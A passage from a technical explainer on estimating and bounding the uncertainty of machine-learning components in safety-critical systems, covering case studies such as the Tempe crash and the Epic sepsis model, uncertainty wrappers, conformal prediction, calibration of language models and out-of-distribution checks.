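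It is harder to say whether such a handler would have been usable. If parked cars and bushes also change classification often, a car that brakes at every change would endanger the traffic behind it. Uber was already worried about false alarms. When its software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, without alerting the operator when that second began. In Tempe the suppression started 1.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. By then the software had been correctly detecting a bicycle in the car's path for a full second, so the crash also belongs in the last row of the table of failures.

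Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The original software did not anticipate such pedestrians, even though the test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally met them. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is the company's own figure, but it suggests that better tracking and a more complete list of expected behaviour could have prevented the death without any uncertainty estimate.

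### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a medical records company, sells a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Such models are usually judged by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model triggered alerts for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of them developed sepsis, and it gave no alert for 67% of the patients who did.

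Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the discrepancy to the training target. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study of 77,000 patients, in which the AUC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

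An uncertainty estimate calibrated on the same billing codes would have contained the same error. Suppose, with invented figures, that of 1,000 patients with low scores, ten have sepsis that appears in the billing records and another fifteen have sepsis that nobody records. The estimated probability of a miss would be 1%, although the true figure is 2.5%. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

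An estimator could have done better with labels based on clinical criteria. The record shows whether anyone has ordered a blood culture, so software could have marked every score before the order as nearly worthless. However, only those scores could have given clinicians new information. The handler would have been correct to discard them, but doing so would have left the hospital without an early warning. Sepsis usually develops over hours, so the lack of a useful prediction mattered more here than a lack of time to respond.

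Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The new version's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. They suggest that the first version may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor and because its developers had compared it with non-clinical labels. If so, most of the improvement came from changing what the model learned, which no software added at run time could have done.

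The second version also illustrates degraded input. Its scores vary widely when a new patient has no complete blood count yet, so on Epic's recommendation the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if that result was missing. This is a simple form of uncertainty handling, since software can detect that a laboratory value is absent. However, between 9.8% and 30.1% of the encounters with sepsis dropped out of the analysis because those patients met the criteria during that hour. At the University of Michigan, where the share was highest, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of all cases. Discarding doubtful scores makes the others look more accurate, but someone still needs to assess the affected patients.

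A difference between hospitals is harder to see in any single record. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37, even though Epic's model had been tuned to each site's patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients, even though each record would have looked ordinary. The performance of the model's first version varied even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* links poorer results to hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A hospital can detect such a difference by comparing scores with outcomes over many patients,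 but this takes weeks or months, which is too late to help the first of them.

### The Goseong robot

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, crushed a technician against a conveyor belt while he was checking whether the robot worked properly. According to a Yonhap report in The Korea Times (2023), the robot had apparently identified him as a box of peppers. If so, this was a perception error of the kind that an uncertainty estimate might reveal.

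The police soon rejected this explanation. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local police station describes the robot as a simple machine for moving boxes onto pallets, without advanced artificial intelligence. Another official denied that it had confused a person with a box. Security footage indicated that the man had approached with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm. Police were still investigating and were also considering technical defects and human error.

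If the official's account is right, the sensor correctly detected a box, so the case is not evidence that learned perception failed. Even an excellent estimate of the sensor's uncertainty would have been low. The hazard depended on whether a person was within reach, which a sensor that looks only for boxes cannot detect, even with more time. A light barrier or a switch that cuts the power during inspections would address that hazard.

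### Counting sources of uncertainty

Three cases cannot show which sources of uncertainty are most common. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, take a broader view. They reviewed 186 studies of cyber-physical systems, in which computers monitor and control physical processes, and recorded the sources of uncertainty that each study discussed:

| Source of uncertainty | Studies | Share |
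|---|---|---|
| Environment and physical processes | 108 | 58.1% |
| Data, sensing and perception | 66 | 35.5% |
| Knowledge, models and decisions | 61 | 32.8% |
| Communication and infrastructure | 61 | 32.8% |
| People | 44 | 23.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 42 | 22.6% |
| Requirements, specification and testing | 30 | 16.1% |
| Operating conditions and computing resources | 21 | 11.3% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because a study can count under several sources. They measure what researchers write about, which may differ greatly from what causes accidents. Weather and physical disturbances are well suited to simulation and mathematical treatment, which may be one reason they appear so often.

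The selection of studies also affects the counts. Khan and colleagues began with 2,960 database records and removed 2,519 before screening, mostly with a filter for chosen journals, conferences and years. A single journal on industrial computing supplied 72 of the final 186 studies. One author did the coding for each research question, although every author helped check the categories.

Khan and colleagues also found that 91 studies place uncertainty mainly in operation, 35 in development or testing, and 59 in both. A wrong training target causes harm in operation, but the mistake is made in development, and the data available in operation may not reveal it. These counts therefore don't imply that runtime handling could prevent about half of all failures.

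A source can also be important despite a low count. Requirements, specification and testing appear in only 30 studies, yet they were central to both well-documented failures above. Uber's developers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and Epic's developers had chosen the wrong definition of sepsis. The Tempe crash would count under at least four of the eight sources, since it also involved perception, path prediction and an inattentive operator.

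## Estimating the uncertainty of an output

An error may leave a trace in the data, such as low contrast or a classification that keeps changing, but a handler needs a number to compare with a limit. Developers can read that number from inside the learned component, calculate it with a separate model around the component, or have the software output a set of possible answers whose size reflects the uncertainty. A number from inside the component is the easiest to get but has no guarantee.

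### Estimates from inside the model

A neural network that classifies images computes a raw score z for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If "person" has a raw score of 5 and "post" has 1, the softmax score for "person" is 98.2%. Nothing in the calculation ensures that the network is right in 98.2% of such cases, even though the score looks like a probability. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) points out that such scores come from the training data and tend to be overconfident, which means they imply fewer errors than the network makes. The scores also add up to 1 even when the image shows neither a person nor a post.

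Temperature scaling is a simple correction in which developers divide every raw score by a constant, the temperature. They choose the temperature so that the resulting probabilities agree with the error rate on data they kept out of training. A temperature of 2 lowers the 98.2% to 88.1%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the answers, and it uses the same temperature whether the camera is in fog or in sunshine.

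Other methods estimate uncertainty from disagreement between predictions for the same input. Developers can train an ensemble of, say, five networks from different random starting points and treat the output for an image as uncertain if the networks give different answers. Bayesian neural networks have a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with one ordinary network, which processes the same image several times with a different random selection of its units switched off each time. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) write in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* that softmax scores and similar outputs mostly capture aleatoric uncertainty, whereas dropout and ensembles approximate epistemic uncertainty. They advise developers to start from what the application needs. For a factory inspection camera, the requirement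 might be that fewer than one in 10,000 products leaves the plant with a defect.

Ensembles and Bayesian networks need a lot of computing power, and *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* notes that they provide no statistical guarantee. Five networks trained on the same pictures can all miss the same kneeling worker. Disagreement between networks is often a useful warning, but no theorem establishes how many errors remain when they agree.

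### Building an uncertainty wrapper

An uncertainty wrapper is a separate, readable model that estimates a learned component's error probability. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced it, using traffic-sign recognition as the example. The wrapper treats the component as a black box, so developers can add one to a network whose inner workings they cannot see.

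The first step is to choose quality factors, which are measurable conditions likely to affect the error rate. For a sign recogniser, these could include rain, darkness, blur, dirt on the lens and the size of the sign in the image. Each factor must be measured at run time, for example with a rain sensor or a small network that recognises rain. The wrapper can therefore use information that the sign recogniser does not receive.

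Next, the developers run the component on labelled images, record which answers are wrong, and use an algorithm to build a decision tree. The algorithm looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates wrong answers from right ones, such as whether more than 2 millimetres of rain are falling per hour. It splits the images by their answer to that question and repeats the search within each part. Each branch ends in a leaf, a group of situations with similar error rates. Engineers can read the tree and question it if, for instance, it gives heavy rain a lower error rate than drizzle.

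The error rates in the leaves are too optimistic at this stage, because the algorithm chose groups that looked as distinct as possible on these particular images, and some of them looked good by luck. The developers therefore sort fresh calibration images into the finished leaves and count the errors again. These images have to represent the conditions of use. From each count, the developers calculate an upper bound on the leaf's error probability at a chosen confidence level. With invented counts and a level of 99.9%, the result might look like this:

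| Situation | Calibration images | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, sign large in the image | 4,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.17% |
| Dry, sign small in the image | 3,000 | 6 | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| Rain | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Low sun | 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |

At run time, the wrapper measures the quality factors, finds the matching leaf and outputs its bound. The recogniser made no errors on the 200 images taken in low sun, but the bound there is still twenty times the bound for large signs in dry weather, because 200 images are too few to rule out an error rate of 3%. Developers prevent even looser bounds by merging leaves that contain too few calibration images.

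In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel give the example of a recogniser that reports a 50 km/h sign in three situations. At 99.99% confidence, the wrapper calculates that the error probability is at most 0.2% in dry weather in Germany and at most 1.7% in rain. When the GPS position is in New York, outside the intended area, the bound is 100%, so the reading can't be relied on, however clear the image is.

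### The binomial bound

Suppose a leaf contains n calibration images and the component is wrong on k of them. If the images are independent and the true error probability is p, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound at confidence level γ is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − γ, summed over i = 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer. At 99.9% confidence, the bound is therefore the error probability at which such a good result would occur only once in 1,000 calibrations. If there are no errors at all, only the term for i = 0 remains:

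(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − γ, so p = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n).

With 1,000 correct answers and a confidence level of 99.9%, this gives 1 − 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.0069.

For small error probabilities, the zero-error bound is close to 3/n at 95% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%. Developers therefore need a little more than twice as many images to raise the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% for the same bound, but a thousand times as many to divide the bound by a thousand. The driverless tractor discussed earlier must not miss more than one person in 100,000. Showing this at 99.9% confidence requires about 690,000 encounters without a miss, or 6.9 million hours of driving at one encounter every ten hours. A wrapper is therefore much better at distinguishing safer situations from riskier ones than at proving that the tractor meets its limit.

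High confidence levels are also necessary because a tree has many leaves, and each bound has its own chance of being too low. With 50 leaves at 95% confidence, two or three bounds could easily be wrong. At 99.9% confidence, the chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong is at most about 5%.

The assumption of independence causes more trouble. In the 2023 medical study, Jöckel and colleagues built wrappers for four small neural networks that identify blood cells from laser measurements. The calibration data contained 2.3 million measurements but came from only 33 donors. The wrappers gave a range for the proportion of each cell type in a donor's blood. For one donor, the range was too narrow to include the true proportion of natural killer cells, and the researchers suspect that dependence between cells from the same donor contributed. In the extreme case, where a network gets a donor's cells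 either all right or all wrong, 33 donors without an error would support an upper bound on the error rate no lower than 13% at the study's 99% confidence level.

Another donor's sample shows how uncertainty estimates depend on labels. The wrapper marked a cluster of cells as highly uncertain, although the network had classified them correctly. The hand-drawn boundaries used as ground truth were wrong there, and the wrapper had been trained on data in which people usually labelled such cells differently. Its estimate was therefore the probability that the network would disagree with a human analyst. The estimate can still help a laboratory, because an analyst who checks the cluster may find the labelling mistake.

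Trees also have abrupt boundaries. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* gives the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, which can move the case into another leaf and sharply change the estimate. The paper compares five smoother alternatives in tests with a driving simulator. Random forests, which average many trees, gave the most promising estimates, but engineers would have to read all the trees to understand a result. Distance is also harder to obtain on the road than in a simulator, where every pedestrian's position is available. A real car cannot measure the distance to someone it has failed to detect unless another sensor has found them.

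### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. For a number such as a future blood value, the set is a band around the forecast. In the widely used split version, developers take n labelled examples that the model has not trained on. They give each example a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the softmax score of the correct answer. Then they sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

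k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the tolerated probability that the set lacks the right answer and the brackets mean rounding up. If this score is q, the set for a new image contains every answer with a softmax score of at least 1 − q.

Suppose a developer has nine calibration images and wants 80% coverage. The sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.62 and 0.85. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, q is the eighth score, 0.62. The set therefore includes every answer with a softmax score of at least 0.38. If a clear image has a softmax score of 0.97 for "person", the set contains only "person". If a shape at dusk has softmax scores of 0.50 for "post", 0.42 for "person" and 0.08 for "animal", the set contains "post" and "person". A machine that receives this second set has to allow for a person, even though "post" is the more likely answer.

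The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new image comes from the same source as the nine others, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all ten scores are sorted. In eight of those positions it is no larger than q, so the set includes the right answer with at least 80% probability. Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information. The guarantee holds however poor the softmax scores are, although a bad model produces larger sets.

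However, small calibration sets can be misleading. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard guarantee averages over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With nine images, the average coverage is 80%, but about 7% of calibration sets give less than 60%. With 999 images, 95% of calibration sets give coverage between about 77.5% and 82.5%.

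Conformal prediction can achieve an α of one in 100,000 with as few as 99,999 calibration examples. A wrapper needs about 690,000 error-free examples for a bound of the same size, because its 99.9% confidence level also accounts for the chance that the calibration set contains unusually few errors.

### Groups that an average conceals

Conformal coverage is also an average over cases, so, like an average error rate, it can hide poor results in fog. If a vehicle spends a tenth of its time in fog and all the failures happen there, a guarantee of 99% coverage still allows the prediction sets for 10% of foggy images to omit the right answer. Statisticians call this average marginal coverage and distinguish it from conditional coverage, which has to hold in each situation separately.

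*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang et al., 2026) reports such gaps in forecasts of brain scans and test results for people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. In one group of patients, conformal bands met their 90% coverage target overall but covered only 83% of visits by those with the most severe symptoms. That figure is based on 40 visits, so three more covered visits would have raised it to 90%. The evidence is stronger across the groups at high clinical risk in two sets of patients, where coverage was 6.1 percentage points too low on average (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9).

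One reason is that forecasts for very ill patients have more large errors, so a band width that suits the whole population is too narrow for them. Collecting more data from everyone does not widen it enough. Calibrating each group separately works only if the group is large enough. If a group has n calibration patients and the band extends only to the largest error among them, its coverage cannot exceed n/(n + 1), or 83% with five patients. For people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, separate calibration with a 95% target covered only 58% of visits.

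Zhong and colleagues combined separate calibration with data pooled from several training rounds, and never let a group's band become narrower than the general one. This restored 90% coverage for the patients with severe symptoms but made their bands 2.1 times as wide, which can leave a forecast too vague to help a doctor. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes two further drawbacks of separate calibration. It can require sensitive personal data, and protecting the most difficult group can enlarge the prediction sets for everyone. In experiments, the paper's alternative method reduced the differences between groups, and its sets were about as small as those of other methods, or smaller.

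Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful prediction sets with the right coverage in every situation. Developers can measure how far coverage in particular situations differs from the target, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides software for this. The guarantee can also fail across the whole population if the data change after calibration (*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, 2026).

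A wrapper has much the same weakness. Its bound for rain is an average over all cases in rain, so it is not specific to faded signs in rain unless the tree separates them. Its advantage is that engineers can see which groups the tree distinguishes and add a factor they think is missing.

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), a study by the wrapper's developers, compared the two approaches with each other and with an estimate from inside the model. The wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single answers, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For sets of answers, a combination of the two did best, in adapting the size of the set to the situation and in conditional coverage. This is plausible, because the wrapper adds information about rain or darkness that softmax scores may not reflect. The choice depends mainly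 on what the handler needs. A wrapper suits a handler that has to decide whether to trust one answer, such as a speed limit, while conformal prediction suits one that can plan for several answers at once, such as a car that slows down because an object might be a cyclist or a pedestrian.

### Several images of the same object

A car approaching a road sign can photograph it many times, so its software can combine the readings. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) examines how much this helps and how to calculate the uncertainty of the combined result. The study used 1,307 image series from a German collection, each showing one sign from an approaching car, and divided them between training, calibration and testing.

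The original pictures had no information on the weather or the state of the camera, so the researchers added nine kinds of defect by computer, including rain, darkness, haze, motion blur, a steamed-up lens and dirt on the sign. They used German weather records and street locations to choose realistic combinations. Each series kept the same setting, except that blur and glare from artificial light could vary from image to image.

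The neural network misread 7.89% of single images. When the software took a majority vote over all the images so far, the error rate fell to 3.69% by the tenth image. Part of this improvement came from the sign being larger and easier to read in the later images.

The vote would have been far more accurate if the errors had been independent. If each of ten images had a 7.89% chance of being misclassified regardless of the others, five or more would be misclassified only about 0.05% of the time. The actual error rate was roughly 70 times as high. Dirt on a sign affects one image after another, as does the low sun that hides a person from the tractor.

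A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows why more votes stop helping. If each of N votes is right with probability p and the average correlation between them is ρ, the share of correct votes has the variance

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

As N grows, this variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead of zero. N correlated votes give the same variance as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten images are equivalent to about 1.8 independent images, and a million are equivalent to no more than two.

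The combined reading needs an uncertainty estimate of its own. Groß and colleagues compared several rules, which give very different answers. The table applies them to three readings of a sign with uncertainties of 10%, 5% and 20%, in that order, and then gives the scores from the traffic-sign study:

| Reading and uncertainty rule | Result for the three readings | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
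| Single image with its own estimate | 20% for the latest image | 0.0661 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Majority vote, latest estimate | 20% | 0.0498 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Majority vote, naive: multiply the estimates | 0.1% | 0.0490 | 5.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Majority vote, worst case: take the highest | 20% | 0.0588 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Majority vote, opportune: take the lowest | 5% | 0.0481 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Majority vote, time-aware wrapper | Depends on the leaf | 0.0356 | 0 |

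The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated error probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Lower scores are better. A stated uncertainty of 10% gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from stating less uncertainty than the observed error rate justifies.

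The naive rule would be correct if errors were independent. They are not, so it was by far the most overconfident rule, although its Brier score was slightly better than that of the latest estimate. A designer who looked only at the Brier score could therefore choose a rule that makes a car rely too heavily on its readings. The worst-case rule was hardly ever overconfident, but it made many good readings look doubtful, which leads to needless braking in practice. The opportune rule is sound if no single estimate is too low, but when one is, this rule is especially likely to select it.

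The time-aware wrapper learns the effect of repetition from data instead of assuming a rule. It adds four facts about the series to the quality factors: the share of readings that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different answers, and the total certainty of the readings that agree. The developers then grow and calibrate a second decision tree with these facts. Of the four, the share in agreement and the total certainty were enough to reach the best Brier score in this study.

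The wrapper clears its memory only when a tracking program detects, from a sign's position, that the sign is new. The software in the Tempe crash, by contrast, discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever its classification of her changed.

The time-aware wrapper gave its lowest bound on the error probability, 0.0072 at 99.9% confidence, in 65.9% of cases. The single-image wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases. This is a large improvement for software that needs no extra sensor. However, an error probability of 0.7% per reading is still high for a safety function, and the car also has to handle the remaining third of cases, where the bound is higher.

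The bound also calls for some caution because the calibration images showed only 392 different signs, each with 28 simulated combinations of defects. If errors depended entirely on the sign, there would in effect be only 392 independent samples, and the lowest bound they could support, even with no errors, would be 1.7%. The different defects add variety, but the samples are still not fully independent. The researchers also knew exactly which defects they had added, whereas a real car would have to measure rain and dirt with imperfect sensors. They expect the results to carry over to real images because the defects are realistic and other studies have found similar gains from combining readings.

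### Large vision and language models

Since 2023, developers have begun to use much larger models that answer questions about images in words or control robots. Such a model can include a stated confidence in its output, but this is often unhelpful. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small models on 100 photographs of food with simulated defects such as blur, glare, compression and low light. One model, Qwen2-VL, identified 99% of the clean photographs correctly but only 22% in severe low light, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition.

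The probabilities that Qwen2-VL assigned to the pieces of text in its answer were more informative. Under most conditions, a correct answer had a higher average probability than a wrong one more than 90% of the time. But some of these results rest on very few errors, with only one on the clean photographs. In severe low light the figure fell to 62%, which is not clearly better than chance. Temperature scaling fitted to clean images made matters worse in that condition, since it cannot add information that the original confidence lacks. Ferdous recommends checking brightness before the image reaches the model, much as a wrapper checks a quality factor.

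Larger models can estimate their uncertainty better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence using the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing among four answers with 25% confidence each time gives an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 0.103, but five of the 15 scored worse than guessing. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so developers cannot assume that a model that answers well also estimates its confidence well. Both leading models now have stronger successors, and some of the questions were deliberately unanswerable, so the scores are a poor guide to any particular product in a hospital or factory.

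Developers can also train a model to estimate its confidence more accurately. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.421 to 0.098 in one family of vision-language models. However, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that models trained this way did not base their confidence more closely on the visual input or their reasoning. A model can achieve a small average gap by learning which types of question are usually hard, but that would not help it detect that a particular image is unreadable.

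Developers can use a separate estimator even when they cannot see inside a model. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) trains a small classifier to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Its inputs include existing uncertainty scores, such as how much 20 additional answers to the same question differ in meaning, and the model's record on the 20 most similar past questions. For GPT-4.1 on a set of short factual questions, the classifier reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.325 to 0.040, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.183. On a set of real search queries, temperature scaling did slightly better than the classifier. The method resembles a wrapper, but it gives a best estimate instead of an upper bound. Developers who need a bound could group answers by this estimate and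 count the errors in each group on fresh data.

Voting among several models has the same problem as combining images of a dirty sign, because the models can share the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Agreement between two leading models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. A designer who wants an independent check may do better with a different kind of sensor than with another model.

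For robots, researchers have adapted conformal prediction to whole tasks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a robot that uses a vision-language model to check its planned actions, often several times during one task. Each calibration score comes from the moment in a task when the model gave a correct action its lowest probability. The guarantee then covers the whole task, so the steps within it do not have to be independent, although the tasks still have to resemble those used for calibration. Calibrating the tractor's detector this way would mean counting encounters instead of images, and the requirement is also stated in encounters. However, a long encounter with hundreds of images would supply only one calibration sample.

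Other robot systems change their thresholds during a task, because a signal that is normal while the arm reaches for a cup may indicate failure once it should be holding the cup. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that developers generally calibrate such failure detectors under the same conditions they trained the robot in. It investigates whether deliberately altered scenes can make the detectors more robust when conditions change.

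## Recognising inputs outside the conditions of use

An error bound calculated from calibration data applies only to situations like those in the data. Suppose developers calibrated an uncertainty wrapper for a tractor's person detector on summer images, and the tractor is now working in snow. The wrapper's decision tree still sorts every image into one of its leaves, such as "dry, good light", and outputs the bound for that leaf, perhaps 0.2%. The true error probability in snow might be 0.2% or 60%, so the system needs a separate check on whether it is still within its conditions of use.

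*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives a formula for combining the two. If b is the error bound within the conditions of use and s is the probability of being outside them, the overall probability of a dangerous failure is at most

b(1 − s) + s.

Nobody knows the failure probability outside the conditions of use, so the formula includes the final s to cover the worst case, in which the component always fails there. With b = 0.2% and s = 1%, the result is 1.2%, six times the original bound. For a tractor that may overlook only one person in 100,000, s alone would have to be smaller than one in 100,000. Developers can estimate s from expert judgement and records of past use, such as how often cars cross a border where the road signs change. The wrappers that Jöckel and colleagues describe have a separate scope model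 that estimates s at run time.

Engineers have three main ways to check for unfamiliar conditions:

| Check | Inputs | Computation | Output | Delay | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on conditions | Position, speed, light, missing values | Compare each value with a fixed range | Inside or outside | Almost none | Conditions that nobody listed or no sensor measures |
| Out-of-distribution detector | One image or record, sometimes with the model's internal values | Score how unlike the training data it is | A score, then accept or reject | A fraction of a second | Errors on familiar-looking inputs |
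| Batch distance | Dozens to thousands of recent inputs | Compare their distribution with that of the training data | One distance for the whole batch | Seconds to weeks | Single odd inputs and rare classes |

### Limits on measurable conditions

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) tests several checks on a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. One check compares six measurements of the aircraft's position and attitude with their ranges for a normal approach. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll no more than 10 degrees to either side. Fixed rules like these are easier to verify and certify than a neural network, and the software can apply them before the network processes the image.

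Such rules are also useful before release. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images met the limits, so the researchers removed the rest. However, they couldn't enforce every condition. The system was meant only for clear daylight, but the image data included no weather information, so an aircraft in fog would pass the check.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign recogniser built for Europe to show what such limits leave out. A location check would normally rule out Chinese signs. However, the network may have failed to learn some European signs that are within the conditions of use, either because they are rare and appear in only a few training images or because of how its developers set up the training. A location check cannot detect these gaps.

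### Scoring a single input

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input differs from the training data. Dario and colleagues built a simple one that measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. It can detect fog or sensor noise, but might accept a picture of a motorway with ordinary brightness and contrast.

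Other detectors use the network's internal values, which contain more information about an image's content. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far an image's internal values are from the centre of the nearest class, relative to how much they normally vary. If a value usually varies by about 2 units, an image 10 units from the centre is five times the usual variation away. Some detectors reject images with a low softmax score.

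Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these methods have a basic flaw. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal values did not contain the information needed to do so. Softmax scores have a different problem, because they are also low for familiar images that are hard to classify. Li and colleagues found that larger networks, ensembles and training on examples of unfamiliar images do not remove the flaw.

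### Comparing a batch with the training data

A hundred slightly dark images in a row suggest that a lamp has failed or the lens is dirty, though a single one may be normal. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos et al., 2020) proposes a method for detecting such changes. During development, the software stores the distribution of each input feature within each class. In operation, it collects a batch of inputs, groups them by predicted class, since the true classes are unknown, and measures how far their distributions are from the stored ones. The system continues if the distance is small, collects more data if it is borderline, and hands over to a person or another method if it is large.

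One measure that SafeML uses is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tractor's camera measures brightness from 0 to 100, and that its last ten images have the values 12, 18, 25, 31, 34, 38, 47, 55, 68 and 74:

| Brightness no higher than | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 10% | 30% | 60% | 85% | 100% |
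| Last ten images | 20% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap | 10 points | 30 points | 20 points | 15 points | 0 |

At these five levels, the largest gap is 30 percentage points, so the distance is 0.3. (A full calculation would compare the distributions at every brightness value.) Ten images are too few to draw a conclusion, because chance could produce a gap this large. If the training set is very large, the new images are independent and nothing has changed, the probability that n images give a distance above d is at most

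2 × exp(−2nd²).

For ten images and a distance of 0.3, this is 33%. A larger batch, or window, makes false alarms rarer but takes longer to fill. Suppose the software uses one image per second, checks each full window once, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds 0.2. The table also shows how often it would overlook a real change in which the share of images with a brightness of 40 or less rises from 30% to 60%:

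| Window | Time to fill | False alarms per eight-hour shift, at most | Probability of overlooking the change, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 images | 30 seconds | 174 | 18% |
| 60 images | 1 minute | 8 | 7% |
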